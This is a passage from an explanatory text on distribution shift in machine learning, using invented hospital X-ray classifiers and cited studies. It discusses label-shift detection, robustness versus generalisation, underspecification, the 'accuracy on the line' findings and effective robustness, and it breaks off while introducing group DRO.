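The noise increases by the same amount at each step, but the large network loses 13 points at the first step and 29 at the second. Anyone who tested it only up to level 4 would have thought it almost immune to noise. The ranking of methods changes too. CAD and Mixup, two methods for helping models cope with new settings, perform about equally well at level 4, but Mixup is more than 10 points better at level 6.

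Li and colleagues looked at which parts of the images the models used. The model from standard training relied on small local details, which were the most predictive features in clean images. Noise easily destroys these details. They found a similar pattern in photographs altered to simulate low light.

Testing a model only under the most severe shift doesn't show how it will perform under milder ones. In some experiments, training on strongly shifted images made models robust to all the milder shifts, but in others it helped little or even reduced accuracy under them. A claim of robustness to noise should therefore specify the range of noise levels it covers and include results from several levels within that range.

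The effects of label shift are easier to predict than those of noise. Under label shift, a model's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, so a hospital that knows both can calculate the model's precision at any prevalence without further tests. If both are 90% and one patient in ten is ill, precision is 50%. No comparable formula predicts how noise will affect a neural network's accuracy.

### Detecting shift without labels

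Hospitals get X-rays immediately but confirmed diagnoses later, if at all, so a warning system that needs no labels would be valuable. For pure label shift, Lipton and colleagues showed that the model's own outputs are enough. If the model has 90% sensitivity and specificity and flags 14% of patients, then

prevalence = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%

The 0.10 is the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags. The method works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. If the share of flagged patients changes by more than chance can explain, the prevalence has changed too.

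The method works only if nothing but the prevalence has changed. Rule M flags half the patients at hospital A and half at hospital C. A monitor that tracked only the rule's outputs would correctly report that the prevalence was the same, but would not detect that accuracy had fallen from 95% to 20%.

Monitors can look for shift in a model's outputs or in the images themselves. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested both approaches on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by changing the mix of patients or scanners in the test data. Monitoring outputs worked better for changes in prevalence, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while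 methods that compared image features detected at least 80%, except for one that used a network with random weights.

Detecting distribution shift is useful partly because changes that affect performance may go unrecorded. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that hospitals may not routinely assess image quality or patients' other illnesses, although performance dropped considerably in some subgroups defined by these factors.

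But a warning doesn't show how to respond. Recalibrating a model's outputs can correct for a change in prevalence, but Roschewitz and colleagues caution that it may make things much worse if the cause is a new scanner. They therefore added a second stage, which estimates the new prevalence and resamples the old data to match it. If the images still differ after resampling, something besides the prevalence has changed.

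A warning may also be unnecessary. If every hospital replaced its marker with one in a different typeface, the images would change but rule O would be just as accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, a monitor that aims to flag only harmful shifts by looking for disagreement between models. The idea is that models which all fit the old data will start to contradict each other when the new data no longer support their answers, as O and M do at C. Under certain assumptions, D3M has statistical guarantees against both false alarms and missed failures, but its detection rates varied more between runs.

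Those assumptions are unavoidable. Hospital C and its twin have the same X-rays, so any label-free monitor must give the same result for both, although rule M is 80% accurate at one and 20% accurate at the other. A monitor of the inputs would also miss the shift in the heart disease example, since the patients' ages and smoking histories did not change.

A few labels can show whether a model is still accurate, even when unlimited unlabelled data cannot. If hospital C confirmed the diagnoses of 20 randomly chosen patients, it would find that rule M got about 4 right, compared with 19 at its old accuracy. Smaller drops take hundreds of patients to detect, but Liu and colleagues also found that a small validation set from the new setting "goes a long way". Hospitals that treat patients based on a prediction need to record the treatment along with the outcome, or the retrained model may stop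 recommending treatments that worked.

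## Is robustness the same as generalisation?

A hospital might confirm a few diagnoses before relying on a model, to find out whether the model is as accurate there as it was elsewhere. Some people call this a test of robustness and others a test of generalisation, and they disagree about whether the two differ.

NIST treats "robustness" and "generalisability" as synonyms without giving a reason. It also treats generalisability as part of accuracy, because it wants measures of accuracy to show that results are "generalizable beyond the training conditions". But NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, so it equates generalisability with one of the conflicting properties and includes it in the other. This looks more like loose wording than a theory of how the concepts relate.

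Many researchers write as if robustness were OOD generalisation under another name, but few argue for this. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022), for example, cites a paper whose title includes both "The many faces of robustness" and "out-of-distribution generalization". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe generalisation and robustness together as "the flip side" of a single problem, and hope that some OOD test will replace i.i.d. tests as the standard way to compare models.

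Freiesleben and Grote hold that robustness is distinct from generalisation. In their view, robustness presupposes that a model generalises under training conditions, and it goes beyond both i.i.d. and OOD generalisation.

### Generalising without being robust

Their case against equating robustness with i.i.d. generalisation comes down to three premises:

1. A model generalises in the i.i.d. sense if its error is low on new examples from the distribution that produced its training data.
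2. A model's performance is robust if it stays stable when something changes, such as the hospital.
3. A model can do the first without the second.

Rule M alone, which follows the scanner's marker, establishes the third premise, because it does well on new patients at hospital A but badly at hospitals B and C.

The second premise needs qualifying, because Freiesleben and Grote also discuss robustness where the distribution never changes. They imagine a data set in which most of the COVID-19 patients happen to be women, so a model learns to diagnose the disease from the shape of the pelvis. It does well on test patients from the same sample and badly on the wider population. Here the sample changes, so on this reading i.i.d. generalisation is itself a kind of robustness to a different draw of patients. The conclusion still holds, because a model that copes with new patients at hospital A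 may still fail at hospital C.

Rule M is what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, a rule that works on i.i.d. test data but fails on OOD data. They sort rules by which data they work on. Rule N, which always answers "no pneumonia", fails even on the training data. A program that memorises its training X-rays works only on those X-rays. Rules M and O both work on new patients from hospital A, but only O, which follows the lung opacity, also works elsewhere.

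"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" shows how a shortcut arises, using a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all fit the training pictures, so those pictures couldn't establish which rule the developers intended.

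Animals do this as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was puzzling because rats see colour poorly.

The shortcut is obvious in the star example, but Grote and colleagues caution that in less clear cases it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship helps or harms robustness. According to Geirhos and colleagues, more data rarely removes the problem, because large data sets have systematic biases too.

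They also point out that a model can generalise out of distribution in ways nobody intended. Neural networks, for example, will confidently label some abstract patterns "guitar", although the patterns are very different from any photograph in the training data. Rule M does the same at hospital C, where it follows the marker exactly as it did at A. We can call this a failure to generalise only after deciding what the model was supposed to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

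### When equally good models differ

A defender of i.i.d. testing could reply that rule M is a special case. The marker is the better predictor at hospital A, so any method that aims for accuracy there will choose it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, and argues that many failures happen even when accuracy in the training setting does not conflict with accuracy elsewhere.

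Suppose the marker at hospital A agreed with the diagnosis in only 80% of cases, as often as the opacity does. Rules O and M would then both be 80% accurate there, and no combination of the two signs would do better. Which rule the developer got could depend on the network's random starting parameters. Yet at hospital C, O would still be right for 80% of patients, and M for 20%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on i.i.d. data.

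This argument is stronger than rule M alone. If robustness were the same as i.i.d. generalisation, two models that were equal in one would also be equal in the other.

Their simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers. One is β, the number of people that each infected person infects per day at the start, and the other is D, the number of days an infection lasts. While almost everyone is still healthy, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

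β − 1/D

The growth rate is 0.2 both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 1.2 and D = 1, so both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well. But in the first epidemic each infected person infects three others on average, and about 30% of the population is ill at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.2 others, and the peak is about 1.5%. A forecaster can't tell from the early data alone which epidemic to expect, so epidemiologists also use outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

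To find out whether the same thing happens in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images. They then gave both groups stress tests, which are tests on inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. Four of these used corrupted versions of the ordinary test photographs, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

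| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A developer who looked only at the ordinary scores would consider the copies interchangeable. The larger BiT models were much more accurate on corrupted images, but their scores still varied far more on images with altered contrast than on ordinary ones.

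The table also shows that underspecification explains only part of these failures. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's score by 56 points, and a favourable random seed recovered only a few of them. All 50 copies did badly, so most of the drop had causes they shared. Underspecification mainly explains why the size of a failure is hard to predict.

The researchers found similar variation elsewhere. They trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between the versions' associations of gender with occupation and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Ten versions of a system for diagnosing eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

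These models are old, but the logic doesn't depend on their age. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) took the idea further by training models to differ from one another and counting how many could still solve the task. The more there are, the less the data determines the solution. Such a search might find both O and M in the hospital where the two signs are equally good. The developer would then know there was a choice to make, but would need a doctor or data from another hospital to make it. The paper likewise concludes that underspecified problems require extra information about the task.

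### Being robust without generalising

Freiesleben and Grote say that i.i.d. generalisation is "necessary, though not sufficient" for robustness. Rule N is a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary, because the rule satisfies their formula for robustness with any tolerance, even zero, but is wrong half the time at hospital A.

They argue that a model which fits its training data poorly will most likely also perform poorly after a shift. That is true, including of rule N, but performance that is poor in both places is still stable. They later make a weaker claim, that robustness is only worth analysing in a model that already generalises well enough. This is sensible advice about when to test for robustness, but it doesn't make generalisation part of the concept of robustness.

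Adhikarla and colleagues take the opposite position in their survey of computer vision. They call robustness "orthogonal to performance" and accept that a model with terrible scores on both training and test data can be robust. But they also write that robustness indicates a deeper understanding of the task. These two statements are inconsistent, because Rule N is as stable as a model can be and uses nothing in the image.

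Another option is to build a minimum standard into the definition. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, a tutorial on wireless systems, do this with two conditions. Let *h*(ξ) be a system's cost, such as its error rate, in setting ξ. The system is robust if

- a small change in ξ causes only a small change in *h*(ξ), and
- *h*(ξ) ≤ *t* for every setting in the range, where *t* is the highest acceptable cost.

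If the highest acceptable error is 25%, rule N fails at every hospital and rule O passes at all of them. The definition now requires low error at hospital A, as long as A is in the range, which makes Freiesleben and Grote's claim of necessity true.

Wang and colleagues call meeting both conditions "pure" robustness, and point out that a design can have it and still be much worse than the best one available. They prefer a stricter version, which compares a design's performance across nearby settings with that of the best design for the true setting. If A is the true setting and B and C are its neighbours, the benchmark is the 5% error of rule M, the best rule at A. Rule O's error is never more than 15 points above this benchmark, rule N's is 45 points above it, and rule M's own error rises to 75 points above it at C. The stricter version therefore ranks the three rules as most buyers would,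 with O first. But it makes "robust" cover both quality and stability, so a buyer who hears that a product is "not robust" can't tell which one it lacks.

### Could OOD generalisation do the same job?

None of this counts against people who equate robustness with OOD generalisation, since they already agree that i.i.d. tests are not enough. Freiesleben and Grote still prefer the word "robustness", for three reasons.

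They complain that "o.o.d. generalization" has no stated conditions for success. The term doesn't specify which distributions a model must handle, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or whether the model must also do well on i.i.d. data. This is a fair description of how people use the term. Geirhos and colleagues do give conditions for a good OOD test: it should have a clear shift and a well-defined right answer, and most current models should struggle with it. But these are criteria for choosing a test, and they don't set a pass mark. The last one also means that a test can stop being good when models improve.

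It is easy to fill the gap, though. Write R_P(*f*) for a model's expected error on the training distribution *P*, and R_Q(*f*) for its error on another distribution *Q*. One could say that *f* generalises from *P* to a set of distributions, with tolerance α, if

R_Q(*f*) − R_P(*f*) ≤ α for every *Q* in the set

This is Freiesleben and Grote's definition with accuracy as the target, the distribution as what changes, and a limit on losses only. The draft ISO test does much the same. Anyone who thinks i.i.d. performance should count can add a limit on R_P(*f*), which their formula lacks. Without a specified range and tolerance, "robust" is no clearer than "generalises".

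There is still a difference in what people ordinarily mean by the two words. To generalise is to do well in a new place, while to be robust is to do about as well as before. The last row of this table is an imaginary fourth model:

| Model | Accuracy at A, B and C | Within 5 points of its score at A | At least 75% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule O | 80%, 80%, 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Rule M | 95%, 50%, 20% | No | No |
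| Rule N | 50%, 50%, 50% | Yes | No |
| Fourth model | 95%, 85%, 85% | No | Yes |

The fourth model is more accurate than rule O at every hospital, although only O is robust. Most hospitals would rather have the fourth model, so accuracy after the move usually matters more to a buyer than the size of the drop.

Freiesleben and Grote's next reason is that robustness can apply to things other than performance, such as individual predictions or explanations of them. They report that methods for highlighting the parts of an image a model relied on can give very different results when a little noise is added. It would be odd to say that such an explanation fails to generalise, but natural to say that it isn't robust.

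Robustness can also be bad. Some methods that explain a model by highlighting parts of its input produce similar pictures even when researchers change the model, so users can't learn much about the model from the pictures. By contrast, "generalises well" is nearly always praise. But this difference matters little for NIST's definition, which concerns only the level of performance.

Their last reason is that robustness is a causal notion, whereas OOD generalisation only compares results on two sets of data. If a model performs worse at hospital B, which runs it only at night, a developer who wants to repair it needs to know whether the hospital or the time of day caused the drop. The staff at B will go on using it at night, so they mostly need the comparison of results.

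This reason is weaker than it first appears, because Freiesleben and Grote themselves say that any distribution shift can be described as an intervention on the process that generates the data. If so, researchers can also study OOD generalisation causally, for instance by erasing the marker from hospital A's X-rays and retesting rule M.

For accuracy under stated shifts, choosing between "robustness" and "OOD generalisation" is mostly a matter of convention. NIST gives "robustness" and "generalizability" the same definition, which is defensible if "generalizability" means performance beyond the training conditions, as NIST's remark about accuracy suggests. But the shared definition will mislead anyone who knows "generalizability" from a textbook, where it usually refers to performance on new data from the same distribution. M is highly generalisable in that sense.

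### Extrapolation and uncertainty

Extrapolation means predicting outside the region the training data covers. If a model has learned from patients aged 20 to 80, predicting for a 50-year-old is interpolation and predicting for a 95-year-old is extrapolation. The boundary is much harder to draw for images, because researchers disagree about what region a set of images covers.

Freiesleben and Grote hold that extrapolation, unlike robustness, also requires the relation between inputs and correct answers to stay the same. Every combination of marker and opacity at hospital C also occurs at A, so rule M fails at C without extrapolating. Freiesleben and Grote conclude that extrapolation is at most a sub-type of robustness. Even this claim may be too strong, because a rare kind of X-ray can be missing from the training data by chance and turn up later at the same hospital, without any shift.

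Uncertainty estimation differs from robustness in how it treats unlikely events. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the next customer will resemble hospital A, and a 5% chance each for B and C. Rule M then has a higher expected accuracy than rule O, at 89% compared with 80%. But a robustness test treats every setting in the range equally, however improbable, so M fails because of B and C.

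Freiesleben and Grote suggest using robustness to judge a model as a whole and uncertainty to judge individual predictions, so that a doctor knows when to ignore the software. This division is not settled. *Robustness quantification* (2025) proposes measuring the reliability of each prediction as an alternative to estimating its uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish robustness from adaptivity. In fog, an adaptive driver checks the visibility and adjusts the lights, while a robust driver goes slowly however thick the fog is. If a developer retrained a model on hospital C's diagnoses, it might do very well there, but that would be adaptation and wouldn't show that the original model was robust.

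### Measuring robustness without accuracy

If robustness is a separate property, researchers should be able to measure it separately. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, object that researchers mostly measure it "through the lens of standard generalization", using scores such as accuracy, without a theoretical justification. They propose a score that is based on posterior agreement and needs no labels.

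The basic method compares the probabilities that a model gives to each answer before and after a change. For one X-ray, the score is the product of the two probabilities of "pneumonia" plus the product of the two probabilities of "no pneumonia". A model that gives pneumonia a probability of 90% both times scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the probability switches from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.18. If it is 50% both times, the score is 0.5, so the score is highest for definite answers that stay the same. The full method also rescales the model's confidence across the whole data set.

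Carvalho and colleagues tested the score on adversarial changes and data from new settings, and found that it distinguished between models better than accuracy-based measures did. Comparing answers can reveal a change that moves a model's mistakes to different patients, even if its accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a tester erases the marker from every X-ray at hospital A. Rule M changes its answer for half the patients, because half the images had the marker, while rules O and N change none of theirs. Comparing the answers before and after therefore shows that M relies on the marker, without any confirmed diagnoses. But O and N both get perfect scores for agreement, so a buyer still needs confirmed diagnoses to find out which of them works.

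The score is also designed for covariate shift, but the move to hospital C is a concept shift. Rule M would give the same answer with the same confidence for the same image at A and at C, so the agreement would be perfect even though the answer would usually be right at A and wrong at C.

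## Does test accuracy predict accuracy under shift, and can training improve on it?

A developer with data only from hospital A can measure a model's accuracy there and wants to know what it implies about accuracy at other hospitals. A model's ordinary accuracy is its score on test data from the training distribution, and its shifted accuracy is its score on data from another distribution. If the two always rose together, developers could raise shifted accuracy just by raising ordinary accuracy. They do not always rise together. Rule M, which follows the scanner's marker, is more accurate at A than rule O, which follows the lung opacity, but far less accurate at C. Those rules are invented, however, and the first large studies of real image classifiers found that ordinary and shifted accuracy did rise together.

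### Rebuilding two famous test sets

By 2019, researchers had reused the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost a decade, which raised the suspicion that their models did well only on those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding both test sets. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the source of the originals, and hired online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 new pictures, and two graduate students took the role of the original labellers.

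Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Overuse of the old test sets is a more serious candidate. If it were the cause, later models would have the most inflated scores, and their lead over earlier models would shrink on new pictures. In fact their lead grew. With accuracies in per cent, the results lay close to these lines:

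- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the original ImageNet test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original test.

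The result is reassuring about test sets but raises a concern about tolerances. Accuracy fell by about 11 points on a careful copy of the benchmark, even though the team tried to change nothing. A model with a tolerance of 5 points would therefore have failed a robustness test that used this copy.

### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated natural shifts from synthetic ones. In a natural shift, the new pictures are unaltered but people took or collected them differently. In a synthetic shift, a computer alters existing test pictures, for example by adding noise or fog. Synthetic shifts are easy to make and the old labels still apply, so it would be convenient if they could stand in for natural ones. For each of several natural shifts, including ObjectNet's familiar objects in unusual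 settings, Taori and colleagues identified the two most closely correlated synthetic shifts.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern in the rebuilt test sets held. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data.

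Miller and colleagues first converted both axes to a probit scale, because a straight line in plain percentages can predict impossible accuracies. The CIFAR-10 line above, for example, predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the original test. The probit scale replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%.

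On this scale, the models fell almost exactly on a line for many shifts. In the table, R² measures the fit. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation in accuracy under shift.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
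| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the CIFAR-10 line but not off it. Even models trained on 1% of the data lay on the same line. Miller and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line". The pattern suggested that improving test accuracy was a reliable way to improve accuracy under shift, though they left open whether it was the best way.

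They also found exceptions, including random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. The Camelyon17 test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. This shift is the closest in the study to moving X-ray software to another hospital, and the 95% figure would have been of very little use to a buyer there.

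### Effective robustness

Where a line does exist, a model with high shifted accuracy may simply be a good model in general. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed measuring what is left after subtracting the line's prediction:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy that the line predicts

Suppose a model scores 76% on the original ImageNet test and 70% on the rebuilt one. The line predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2, or about 64%, on the rebuilt test. The performance drop is 76 − 70 = 6 points, and the effective robustness is 70 − 64 = +6 points. A typical model with the same original accuracy would have lost 12 points, twice as many.

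The two measures can rank models differently because the line predicts different drops for models with different ordinary accuracies. Three of Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models show this. The first two are neural networks, and the third uses random features, an older method.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 93.6% | +1.9 |
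| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 89.4% | +0.3 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 72.0% | +1.1 |

Random features lost twice as many points as the Wide ResNet, so it looks much less robust judged by the drop in accuracy. But the line predicts an even larger drop for such a weak model, so random features has slightly higher effective robustness. The margin of error on 2,000 pictures is between one and two points, so chance could easily explain the 0.8-point difference in effective robustness, but not the difference in drops.

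On these figures, random features is a poor choice for anyone who needs a CIFAR-10 classifier, because it is much less accurate on both tests. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who has invented a training method and wants to know whether it helps with shift in particular or just produces a better model. A standard that sets a maximum drop in accuracy, as the draft ISO test does, doesn't use the line. Effective robustness would be awkward to use in a standard because it depends on which other models define the line. If every developer adopted a method that halved the usual drop in accuracy, the line would move up and each model's effective robustness would return to about zero.

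### Noisy labels can reverse the line

The line is not a general law, so the model with the best ordinary accuracy may not be the best elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which it is the worst. For this to happen, the model must memorise wrong labels and use "nuisance features", details unrelated to the task, which then change in the new setting.

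In one experiment, researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world helped to predict the label, and randomly corrupted each label with a probability of 50%. Among networks that fitted all of these labels, those with higher ordinary test accuracy had lower accuracy under shift. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do. They also rose together, though less strongly, when the labels were noisy but training stopped before the networks had memorised them.

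Memorising wrong labels can make a model less accurate under shift. A mislabelled picture has the same relevant features as correctly labelled pictures of the same thing, so a model can fit the wrong label only by using irrelevant details. The more wrong labels there are, the more such details it needs. Each one does little harm on familiar data, but their effects can add up in a new setting.

Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" when its total score is positive, and a patient with pneumonia gets a score of 10. At a new hospital, each irrelevant feature the model uses changes the score by −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. With 16 such features, the total change averages −8 with a standard deviation of 4, and the model misses the diagnosis about 31% of the time. With 100 features, the total change averages −50 with a standard deviation of only 10,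 so the model misses the diagnosis almost every time. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models, provided that the shift tends to push against the model's answers.

This also means that more data can lower accuracy under shift. In the simulations, larger training sets always raised ordinary accuracy, but they lowered shifted accuracy if some labels were wrong. Corrupting labels with a probability of one half is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Stopping training early is an easy precaution because it is already a standard technique.

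### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Two papers from 2025 raise a more fundamental objection: the line may reflect the tests more than the models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks for distribution shift do not include shifts that make shortcuts harmful. A model that relies on shortcuts therefore does well on them and appears robust.

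According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a test is useful only if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses or becomes weak enough in the new setting. The X-ray rules show how weak the correlation must be. Suppose each model follows the marker for some randomly chosen share of patients and the opacity for the rest. The more a model uses the marker, the more accurate it is at hospital A. Suppose also that at a new hospital, D, the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases.

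| Hospital | Marker agrees with diagnosis | Rule O | Rule M | Change for each point gained at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 80% | 90% | +0.67 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 50% | −2 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The marker is less reliable at D than at A, but the models still lie on a rising line and rule M still has the highest accuracy. The slope turns negative only where the marker agrees with the label less than 80% of the time, and so less often than the opacity does. A benchmark made from A and D would therefore include a distribution shift and still give higher scores to models that use the shortcut.

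Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The model could therefore miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a tube would not reveal the problem, even if the images came from another hospital.

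Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritising benchmarks without accuracy on the line and looking for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic. Their argument is convincing when the goal is to find out whether a model uses shortcuts, but it doesn't justify discarding the other benchmarks, because a test that is "misspecified" for that purpose can suit another well. For example, a company that will classify next year's satellite images has good reason to test on later satellite images, and it would be useful to know if the models with the best ordinary accuracy also do best there.

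### What an average can hide

Averaging can also produce a rising line. Suppose a test set has nine patients from hospital D for every one from hospital C. Rule M is right about 90% of patients from D and 20% of those from C, so it scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%, while rule O scores 80%. Rule M, which is better at A, is therefore also better on the shifted test, even though it is wrong about most patients from C.

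In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden groups in real benchmarks. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per benchmark and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used a search procedure to select examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. For each benchmark, the table shows the largest set they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on that set, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation.

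| Benchmark | Shifted examples | Largest set with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, different demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects, different collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
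| Wildlife photographs, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift was +0.86 for the whole set and −0.60 for the 55,000 selected images. The models that did best overall did worse on patients with some conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

A sceptic could say that a search like this is bound to find some subset where the line falls. Even at hospital A, with no shift, the line falls among the 5% of patients whose marker is misleading, because rule O beats rule M on them. A small subset like the 6% in PACS is therefore weak evidence.

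Salaudeen and colleagues have good answers for the larger sets. They chose the examples using some models and measured the correlation on others. When they repeated this on the chest X-rays with two sets of models from different families of network, the correlation was weaker but still negative. Random sets of the same size still showed the rising line, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not just difficult ones. However, Salaudeen and colleagues did not test the selection on new images. A correlation of −0.60 also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the better models lose, which a hospital would need to know. The evidence supports roughly what the abstract in the conference proceedings claims, that the rising line "can be" an artifact of pooling.

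### Forecasting accuracy without labels

Even a perfect line is of limited use to a hospital that wants a forecast, because drawing it requires testing many models on labelled data from the new setting. Other methods try to predict a model's shifted accuracy from unlabelled data. One uses the model's confidence. If the model classifies 90% of the validation images correctly, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If only 70% of the images from a new hospital exceed that level, the forecast accuracy for that hospital is 70%.

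*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most ranked models well under synthetic changes such as added noise but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly tested them on synthetic changes, so the methods looked more dependable than they were.

For methods that use confidence, the difference depends on whether the shift lowers the model's confidence. Noise often does, so the forecast falls along with accuracy. But rule M's confidence is as high at hospital C as at A, so the forecast for C would still be about 95%.

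### Three ways to train a model

If better ordinary accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, developers might do better to aim for robustness directly. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model *h* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples:

minimise (1/*n*) × Σ loss(*h*(x), y)

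Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the examples into groups and chooses the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

minimise the largest value of R_G(*h*) over all groups G

Here R_G(*h*) is the average loss of *h* in group G. Suppose hospital A's developer divides the training patients by whether the marker agrees with their diagnosis, and uses the error rate as the loss:

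| Rule | Error where marker is right (95% of patients) | Error where marker is misleading (5%) | Average error | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| M | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
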